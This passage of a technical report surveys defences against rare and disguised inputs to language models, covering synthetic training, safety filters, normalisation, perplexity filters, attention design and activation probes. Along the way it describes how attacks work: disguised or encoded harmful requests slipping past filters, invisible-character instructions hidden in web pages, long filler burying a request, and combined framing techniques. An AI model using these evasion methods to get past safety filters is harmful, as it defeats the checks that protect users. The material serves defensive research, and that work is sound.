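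### Training on the outputs of random programs

A developer could try to cover easily generated strings in general by training a model on the outputs of random short programs. If each bit of a program is chosen by a coin toss, shorter programs come up more often, and the data follows Solomonoff's prior.

An ideal predictor based on this prior has a strong guarantee. For a sequence of bits whose source has a shortest program of K bits, its total expected squared error is at most

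K × ln 2

however long the sequence is. With a 25-bit program the limit is about 17. No computer can run the ideal predictor, but a neural network trained on enough such data could approximate it.

In *Learning Universal Predictors* (2024), Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues trained networks to predict the outputs of random programs written in a tiny language of seven instructions. The programs ran for up to 1,000 steps, and their outputs had at most 256 symbols. Larger networks predicted better, and outputs of longer programs were harder to predict. The training also made transformers, the type of network behind language models, slightly more accurate on 15 other tasks, such as arithmetic and reversing strings.

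Their main tests measured prediction, transfer and performance on longer sequences, but not resistance to attack. When they trained transformers on two simpler kinds of generated data, the models failed on sequences four times longer than those in training. An older type of network, the LSTM, did better. So training a transformer on short examples of a pattern may not prevent it from failing on extremely long ones.

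Bloem (2025), in *Universal pre-training by iterated random computation*, generated data with randomly initialised neural networks instead of programs. The method starts with a pool of sequences, half of which repeat a single character while the rest are random noise. Random networks repeatedly transform some of the sequences and return the results to the pool, so the data gradually gains structure. A model trained on this data predicted simple real data better than chance without further training. When Bloem fine-tuned such models on real data, including language and code, they learned faster and generalised better. These results don't show that a model handles strange prompts safely.

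Theorists have also begun to study how far the ideal predictor's guarantee holds in practice. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (2026) analyses predictors that only approximate the ideal one or learn from a finite number of sequences. "Robustness" there means robustness to these imperfections, not to attacks.

Even a model that predicts unusual text perfectly might respond to it badly. Language models already find long repetitions easy to predict, as *RepetitionCurse* showed, but they can still lose track of the instruction that came before. Training on random programs teaches a model how a strange string continues, but a chatbot also has to know how to respond when a user sends one, which depends on post-training.

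### Teaching a filter to read disguised text

Safety training offers a more direct test because developers can add disguised requests with the correct labels. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (Oblakov, Sadiekh and Kokuykin, 2026) describes a small filter trained this way to classify Russian and English text as safe or unsafe. Of its 464,092 training examples, 38,729 were disguised by one of eight transformations. The disguised examples included both harmful and harmless text, so the filter couldn't simply learn that strange text is unsafe.

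They tested five of the eight transformations on Russian requests, along with three that were not in the training data. There were about 345 harmful and 450 harmless requests for each:

| Change to the request | Training examples | Harmful requests missed | Harmless requests flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 4.1% | 5.3% |
| Symbols inserted | 6,474 | 9.9% | 8.4% |
| Symbols replaced | 6,299 | 12.2% | 12.7% |
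| Random capitals | 6,163 | 13.6% | 19.3% |
| Russian in Latin letters | 3,566 | 8.1% | 13.1% |
| Wrong keyboard layout | 3,548 | 12.5% | 26.2% |
| All lower case | 0 | 4.6% | 3.3% |
| All capitals | 0 | 7.0% | 17.3% |
| Informal rewriting | 0 | 30.7% | 10.7% |

Even after training, the filter was less accurate on disguised text than on plain text, missing at least twice as many harmful requests under each of the five transformations it was trained on.

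The three untrained changes are too mild to show whether the filter can handle a new encoding. Lower case hardly disguises anything, and training on random capitals probably helped the filter with all capitals. Informal rewriting changes the wording but keeps the text readable, and the filter still missed almost a third of those requests. Oblakov and colleagues didn't test the other three trained transformations, which account for a third of the disguised examples. They also used this test set to make decisions during development, so the figures may be somewhat optimistic.

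### Leaving one transformation out

In a more informative experiment, Oblakov and colleagues removed wrong-layout examples from the training data for an earlier version of the filter. These examples imitate someone typing Russian with the keyboard set to English, so each Russian letter becomes whatever is on the same key. Without them, the share of harmful wrong-layout requests that the filter missed rose from 35.7% to 62.6%, so training on the other transformations clearly wasn't a substitute.

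Even a small difference between the training and test versions of one transformation may matter. The first program used to make training examples turned five Russian letters into punctuation marks, as a real keyboard does. The program that made the test left those letters unchanged and also treated a sixth letter differently. The filter trained on the first version missed 67.5% of harmful wrong-layout requests in the test. After the researchers matched the training program to the test and rebalanced the examples, the miss rate fell to 12.5%.

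The researchers caution that other things also changed between the two versions, so the mismatch may not explain the whole difference. Still, the result is a reason to be wary of tests that use the same generator as the training data. They changed the training data to fit the test, although the original version was closer to what people really type, so the finished filter could do worse on real messages than the 12.5% suggests.

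A single trial hints that the filter would fail on a new family of inputs. When the researchers buried a harmful request under about 80,000 tokens of filler, the filter labelled it safe. The input was roughly twice as long as the longest they had checked the filter could process, and training on disguised letters would not have prepared the filter for such length.

### Misses and false alarms

Adding more examples repeatedly reduced one kind of error and increased the other. The second-to-last version missed 6.1% of harmful wrong-layout requests but flagged 35.8% of harmless ones. Rebalancing the examples raised the first figure to 12.5% and lowered the second to 26.2%.

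Oblakov and colleagues then tried six more rounds of data and one change of training objective, but none reduced both false alarms and misses on disguised text. After one round aimed at false alarms, the share of requests flagged in a public set of harmless requests that sound dangerous fell from 61% to 20%. But misses on disguised harmful text rose from 9.7% to 11.6%, and the researchers rejected that round.

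The filter has only 0.6 billion parameters, so it may have been too small to learn everything at once. Because the researchers kept the size fixed, they can't tell whether the limit was in the model or the data. Size alone doesn't seem to be enough. A 32-billion-parameter model they considered using as a teacher wrongly flagged 82.7% of harmless wrong-layout items in one sample, compared with 25.3% for the small filter.

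Training on rare inputs can also damage a language model's other abilities, as it did when GlitchProber's developers fine-tuned Llama 2 on repetition.

### Larger filters and faster updates

Anthropic has used synthetic data on a larger scale. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes filters trained on generated examples of permitted and forbidden requests, including translations and versions rewritten in the style of known attacks. In an automated test, the filters cut the success rate of attacks from 86% to 4.4%, while refusals of ordinary traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points. This suggests that the trade-off can be much milder than in the small Russian filter. But the test compared using the filters with using none, so it doesn't show how much the rewritten examples contributed.

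*Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) tests generalization more directly. When a new attack appears, a language model writes many variations of it, and the developer fine-tunes a filter on them. After seeing one example of each attack strategy, the best filter cut the success rate of similar attacks by a factor of more than 240. The factor was more than 15 for altered versions of the same strategies, which is strong generalization within a family of attacks, though much weaker than on close copies. Someone still has to notice the first example, so the method reduces how long an attack works but doesn't prevent it.

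Attackers can also combine techniques. Shida, Imai and Kansa (2026), in *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment*, report that one technique for framing a request succeeded against OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b in one of seven categories of harm, while combinations succeeded in up to five. They tested only one of their three techniques alone, so one of the other two could account for much of the increase. The result is therefore weak evidence that safety training doesn't automatically extend to combinations.

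### Go programs that stayed beatable

A well-known warning against relying on patches comes from the board game Go. The program KataGo plays far better than any human, but researchers found that it loses to a strange strategy that even amateurs can learn. The attacker lures it into forming a ring of stones and then captures the ring. KataGo's developers responded by adding positions from such games to its training.

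In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) trained new attackers against the patched program, and these won 91% of their games. The researchers also alternated between training an attacker and training a defender for nine rounds. The final defender resisted the earlier attacks, but a new attacker beat it in 81% of games. Most of the successful new attacks still used a ring of stones, so training had fixed the particular attacks it covered but not the whole family of ring attacks.

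Go should be an easier case than language because the rules are fixed, the program can generate unlimited games, and winning is easy to define. But each new attacker needed a lot of training of its own, and inputs found through such a search aren't easy to generate by this report's definition. The patches may therefore still have stopped people who only copied a published trick.

### The best case for coverage

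The case for training on synthetic examples is strongest if the goal is to make attacks more expensive. Developers can generate training examples as easily as attackers generate inputs, using the same rules. If models handled every single-token input, every common encoding and long runs of any word, attackers would have to search for less obvious inputs, which costs money and may leave traces that a provider can detect.

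Variety may also help a model learn a general rule. The StochasTok model learned to add numbers however their digits were grouped, while the model trained on one grouping did not. Larger models may be better at learning general rules than the small ones used in most of these experiments, and may need fewer special examples. For instance, Tülu 3's ordinary post-training improved its harm gap for look-alike letters about as much as for plain text.

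Combinations of transformations are the main obstacle. The eight transformations in the Russian filter's training data make 56 ordered pairs and 336 ordered triples. Giving each combination as many examples as a single transformation has on average would take about 270,000 examples for the pairs and about 1.6 million for the triples. The triples alone would be more than three times the size of the filter's entire training set. A developer would have to train on a sample of the combinations and hope that the model generalized to the rest.

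Nobody seems to have tested, across the whole class of easily generated but rare inputs, whether training on some families protects a model against others. To test this well, researchers could train a model on rare tokens, repetition and several encodings, but leave out another family, such as extreme lengths. They would then test the model on the missing family, along with matched harmless requests, and repeat the experiment with a different family left out each time. If the model improved on families it had never seen, that would be the first good evidence that training on known families can protect against inputs nobody has listed.

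## What can be done without retraining?

A provider can clean or reject unusual input before the model reads it, and can monitor the model's internal activity while it answers. These defences need no new training examples, but each covers only part of the problem, and the broader ones also reject ordinary text. Developers of new models can also change the design to use either attention that needs no sink or input that needs no subword vocabulary.

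### Normalising characters

Unicode, the standard that gives every character a number, often has several characters for what readers would consider the same letter. Normalisation replaces these variants with one form. The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Normalization Forms* (2026) defines four versions. NFKC, one of the two broadest, breaks characters into simpler equivalents, puts any accents in a fixed order, then rejoins letters with their accents.

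| Input | After NFKC |
|---|---|
| ｅａｓｔ (full-width letters) | east |
| 𝐞𝐚𝐬𝐭 (bold mathematical letters) | east |
| еаst (Cyrillic "е" and "а") | unchanged |
| ZWFzdA== ("east" in Base64) | unchanged |
| 3² = 9 | 32 = 9 |

The second row matters for the harm-gap tests, where Tülu 3 refused 44% of harmful requests in bold letters but about 95% in plain text. Normalising the input should restore most of the lost refusals. NFKC doesn't change Cyrillic look-alikes, because Unicode treats them as different letters. It also doesn't change text that contains only basic English letters, digits and punctuation, so Base64, ROT13 and long repetitions stay the same.

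The last row shows the drawback of normalisation, and the Unicode Consortium warns against applying NFKC blindly to arbitrary text. A provider could give the normalised copy only to a safety filter and let the model read the original. In either case, the program should normalise the complete prompt, because joining two normalised strings can produce one that isn't normalised.

Look-alike letters need a separate table. The Unicode Consortium publishes one with about 6,565 characters, but paultendo points out in *confusables.txt and NFKC disagree on 31 characters* that it is meant for detecting look-alikes, not replacing them. Using it to replace letters in Russian text would turn "сор" (litter) into the English word "cop". A program can avoid this by flagging only words that mix alphabets, but it then misses words written entirely in look-alikes.

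Normalising training data can also remove useful examples. *DeBERTa-ConPara* (2026) describes a detector of AI-written text whose developers first normalised both its training data and the text it checked. They later stopped normalising the training data because doing so had removed the disguised examples that the detector could learn from.

It is safer to process user input the same way the developers processed the training data. Land and Bartolo found that even the tab and the carriage return, which is used to end lines in many Windows files, appear untrained in GPT-2. They suspect a mismatch between the text prepared for training and the text the model later receives. Converting carriage returns to ordinary line breaks would easily fix the carriage-return problem. Tabs are harder to replace because some programming tools depend on them.

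### Invisible characters and control tokens

Some Unicode characters take up no space on the screen, so a web page can contain instructions that its readers can't see. *Reverse CAPTCHA* (Graves, 2026) tested whether five models from OpenAI and Anthropic would follow such instructions. The models followed them at most 1.1% of the time without tools or any hint about the encoding. When the models could run code, the rate ranged from 0% to 11%. When the prompt also explained the encoding, the most susceptible combinations reached 98% to 100%.

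Graves recommends stripping Unicode's invisible "tag" characters and suspicious runs of zero-width characters. Removing every zero-width character would damage text in Indic scripts and break emoji made of several joined parts. Even tag characters have a legitimate use in the emoji for the English flag.

A provider can reduce the risk of unnoticed damage by keeping the original input. *Unvalidated Trust* (2025) advises comparing it with the cleaned version, recording every character that the cleaning program dropped or replaced, and raising an alert when hidden characters appear in risky places such as code.

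Control tokens, such as the markers between turns in a chat, are easier to handle. If a tokenizer converts a marker's written name into the real control token, a user can forge the end of a turn. The provider can switch off this conversion for user text, so that the name reaches the model as ordinary text. Programmers can still ask about the marker, which they couldn't do if the provider deleted its name from their messages.

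Searching the text for these names can still miss a special token. Land and Bartolo found that StarCoder 2's tokenizer has no entry for one byte and substitutes the end-of-text marker for it. A second check, on the token numbers, would catch this and any reserved tokens. For other rare tokens, a provider can use a replacement table such as GlitchPatch's.

### Decoding before checking

A scanner can decode Base64 text before checking it, since normalisation can't reveal the message. *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision* (2026), a paper on payments by AI agents, describes a scanner that detects look-alike, zero-width and full-width characters but needs an extra decoding step for Base64 and for the percent codes used in web addresses. To catch nested encodings, it would have to decode the text repeatedly until nothing changed, scanning the result each time.

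The scanner also needs a rule for what to decode. The word "word", for example, is valid Base64 but decodes to three meaningless bytes. The scanner can try all 25 possible shifts of a Caesar cipher, but a general substitution cipher can rearrange the alphabet in about 4 × 10²⁶ ways, and a short request may not contain enough letters for a program to work out which one the sender used. Rivasseau found that some newer models can follow such ciphers when the prompt sets up the cipher.

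### Limits on repetition and length

A limit of 100 consecutive copies would block all the repetitive prompts that produced false attention sinks in Yona and colleagues' tests, because those prompts needed at least about 450 copies. It would not block the mixtures of two tokens that activate the same neurons in Llama 2, and it would also reject ordinary inputs such as a log with the same error on 200 lines or a spreadsheet with a long column of zeros.

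A program could instead shorten the run and tell the model how many copies it removed. This would preserve the information in most logs, but it wouldn't suit a user who needs an exact copy. No published test of this approach seems to exist.

Length limits are similarly blunt. Halving the maximum length cuts the comparisons in standard attention by three quarters, but it also stops customers from using the long documents they pay to process. Providers could set a lower limit for text that a model fetches from the web than for files that users upload. If a message is nearly empty, the software can prompt the user to add something.

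### Perplexity filters

A perplexity filter rejects text that a language model finds too surprising. *HSF* (2024), which compares one such filter with other defences, gives the formula:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ log P(wᵢ | w₁ … wᵢ₋₁))

Here N is the number of tokens, and P is the probability the model assigns to each token, given the tokens before it. If every token has a probability of 1/20, the perplexity is 20.

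Suppose that a string of random Base64 characters splits into tokens of two characters each. There are 64², or 4,096, equally likely pairs, so the best possible guess gives each a probability of 1/4,096, and the perplexity is 4,096. (Base64 that encodes English is less random, so a model that can read it may find it less surprising.)

If the input is one word repeated 1,000 times, the model might give the first copy a probability of 0.01%, the next nine 50% each, and the remaining 990 99% each. The first ten copies have a perplexity of 4.7, but the whole input has a perplexity of only 1.03. A filter with only an upper limit on perplexity will therefore pass the input, and adding more copies lowers the perplexity further.

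Attackers can use the same effect to hide other text. *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* (2026) reports that repeating malicious text lowered its perplexity below that of ordinary documents.

Upper limits on perplexity work against the gibberish prompts that optimisation produces. In *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023), Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues caught almost all such prompts with five models. But the filter also flagged 6% of ordinary instructions on average, or 9% when it checked windows of ten tokens. In *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026), however, the perplexity test flagged none of 3,000 fluent attack attempts, 346 of which succeeded.

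Measuring perplexity over short windows helps to find a single rare token. If a 100-token prompt has a perplexity of 20 and one token's probability falls to one in 100 million, the perplexity of the whole prompt rises only to about 23. The perplexity of a ten-token window containing that token rises to about 94.

### Adding a lower limit

A second limit catches long repetitions but also other predictable text. Suppose each line of a server log has 24 tokens from a fixed template and six random digits, each a single token. After many lines, a model might assign a probability of 99% to each template token and 10% to each digit, which gives the log a perplexity of about 1.6.

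The table applies illustrative limits of 2 and 1,000. The figures for the two film sentences are GPT-2 measurements from *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (2024), and the others come from the examples above.

| Input | Perplexity | Upper limit only | Both limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random Base64 | 4,096 | Blocked | Blocked |
| "This film is goodd" | 1,045 | Blocked | Blocked |
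| "This film is good" | 137 | Passed | Passed |
| Server log | 1.6 | Passed | Blocked |
| One word, 1,000 times | 1.03 | Passed | Blocked |

Lowering the second limit to 1.1 would let this log through. It would still block a log that repeats one identical line, or a table full of zeros, because both are as predictable as the repeated word.

A filter that rejects text with very high or very low perplexity can reject source code for either reason. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) warns that code, web addresses and mathematics can naturally have high perplexity, while *Do People Prefer "Natural" code?* (2019) reports that Java is 8 to 16 times more predictable than English for simple statistical models. Both can be true because brackets and keywords are easy to predict, but passwords and unusual names aren't. A filter that examines short windows could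 easily find both very high and very low perplexity in one file.

The provider can send a suspicious prompt to a slower check instead of rejecting it, as Jain and colleagues suggest. False alarms then delay legitimate work but don't block it.

### Attention without a sink

Models use attention sinks to hold spare weight, since standard attention weights must add up to one. If sᵢ is the score for token i, its weight is

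wᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / Σ exp(sⱼ)

where the sum covers every token that the model can attend to. Developers have three main ways to remove the need for a sink:

- **Sigmoid attention** uses wᵢ = 1 / (1 + exp(−sᵢ)), so each weight is independent and all of them can be close to zero.
- **A learned sink term** adds a constant, exp(b), to the sum in the standard formula. This constant absorbs spare weight, and no token has to.
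- **Gated attention** keeps the standard weights but multiplies the result by a number between zero and one, so the model can turn down an output that it doesn't need.

Gu and colleagues trained models of up to a billion parameters with sigmoid attention, and no sinks appeared. This is good evidence that the rule that attention weights must add up to one contributes to sinks. It doesn't show that these models can handle long repetition, and no one seems to have published a test of that for any of the three designs.

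A model without attention sinks has no special first-token state for later copies of a word to reproduce, so it might not diverge in the usual way. But the instructions can still have too little influence on the output. If all scores are equal, 4,000 copies of a word get 200 times as much total attention as 20 tokens of instructions, and neither a learned sink term nor a gate changes this ratio.

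Sigmoid attention avoids this competition, since extra copies don't reduce the weight on the instructions. However, the total weight can grow without limit. If each instruction token has a weight of 0.5 and each copy 0.001, the 20 instruction tokens contribute 10 in total, while 4,000 copies contribute 4 and 40,000 contribute 40. Very long inputs could therefore be a new kind of rare input, with total weights that never occurred in training.

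Changing the attention formula usually means training a new model, but Yona and colleagues' patch to the sink neurons can stop false sinks in an existing model without retraining.

### Models that read bytes

A byte-level model reads the raw bytes of a text, so it has at most 256 basic units and a few control tokens. It has no rare subword tokens and no alternative ways to split a word. It still has to learn what encoded text means, but some disguises lengthen the text proportionally less in bytes than in subword tokens. "The sun rises in the east." takes 26 bytes in plain text, 31 with look-alike letters and 36 in Base64, whereas the typical token counts given earlier were 7, 13 and 21.

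Some rare units remain, because thirteen byte values never occur in valid UTF-8 and a model trained on valid text never learns them. A provider can reject invalid text before it reaches the model, but valid text can still contain characters from rare scripts, whose byte sequences the model has hardly seen. Repeating one letter still repeats one unit, so it can still create false attention sinks.

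Reading raw bytes instead of tokens makes length a bigger problem. A common rule of thumb for English is about four characters per token, so a million tokens become about four million bytes, and standard attention needs about 16 times as many comparisons. Land and Bartolo noted in 2024 that this usually makes a model much slower. Specialised designs can recover some of the speed, but few developers had adopted them at the time.

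### Probes that read the model's activations

A filter that reads the prompt has to decode it independently. A probe, which is a small classifier that reads the model's activations, can use whatever the model has understood. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (He, Sel and colleagues, 2026) describes probes trained to recognise requests and answers related to biological weapons. The probe for Llama 3.1 8B has only 262,000 parameters. It classifies the text using several parts of it, so one alarming word is less likely to trigger it.

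The probe's accuracy is given as AUROC, the chance that it scores a random harmful example higher than a random harmless one. Guessing gives 50%, and the probe scored 99.9% on plain text.

They then encoded the users' messages in five ciphers. Llama couldn't read any of them at first, so the researchers fine-tuned a separate copy of the model on each cipher but didn't retrain the probe.

| Cipher | Before Llama learned it | After Llama learned it |
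|---|---|---|
| Characters written as numbers | 61.3% | 98.0% |
| Letters reordered within words | 62.0% | 98.8% |
| Letters written as grid positions | 61.5% | 97.1% |
| Neighbouring letters swapped | 64.2% | 98.9% |
| Random letter substitution | 61.5% | 98.7% |

The probe is nearly useless when the model can't read the cipher, but then the model can't answer the request either. Once the model can read it, the probe works almost as well as on plain text. This is the best evidence so far that a defence can keep up with a model's reading ability, as Wei and colleagues argued safety mechanisms must.

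A probe with a high AUROC can still raise many false alarms. If one request in 10,000 is harmful, a probe that flags 1% of harmless requests raises about 100 false alarms for every harmful request. One of the main test sets compares attacks with ordinary chats, which differ in topic as well as in harm. All the probes did worse on harmless prompts that mention dangerous diseases, so matched harmless controls are as important for testing probes as for testing refusals.

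He and colleagues didn't test the probe against text designed to fool it. A probe for harmful content might also miss a prompt that repeats a word to make the model leak training data, because the prompt contains no harmful request.

### Coverage and costs

Where no direct test exists, the entries below follow from how the defence works.

| Defence | Rare tokens | Repetition | Unusual encodings | Extreme lengths | Main cost |
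|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NFKC normalisation | A few | No | Full-width and bold letters | No | Changes formulas and formatting |
| Look-alike table | No | No | Look-alike letters | No | Can garble Russian or Greek |
| Stripping invisible characters | No | No | Hidden text | No | Can break emoji and Indic text |
| Decoding before scanning | No | No | Known encodings | No | Extra time and false decodings |
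| Blocking control tokens | Control and reserved tokens | No | No | No | Very little |
| Replacing glitch tokens | Most known ones | No | No | No | A new table for each model version |
| Repetition limit | No | Simple runs | No | Repetitive padding | Blocks some logs and tables |
| Length limit | No | Very long runs | No | Long inputs | Blocks long documents |
| Perplexity, upper limit | Some, with short windows | No | Random-looking text | Random padding | Blocks typing errors and some code |
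| Perplexity, both limits | Some, with short windows | Yes | Random-looking text | Random or repetitive padding | Also blocks logs and tables |
| Sink-neuron patch | No | Prevents false sinks | No | No | Small losses in some models |
| Attention without sinks | No | May help; untested | No | No | Usually needs a new model |
| Byte-level input | Removes subword tokens | No | Removes alternative splits | Makes them worse | A new, often slower model |
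| Activation probe | Untested | Untested | Harmful text the model can read | Untested | False alarms and access to activations |
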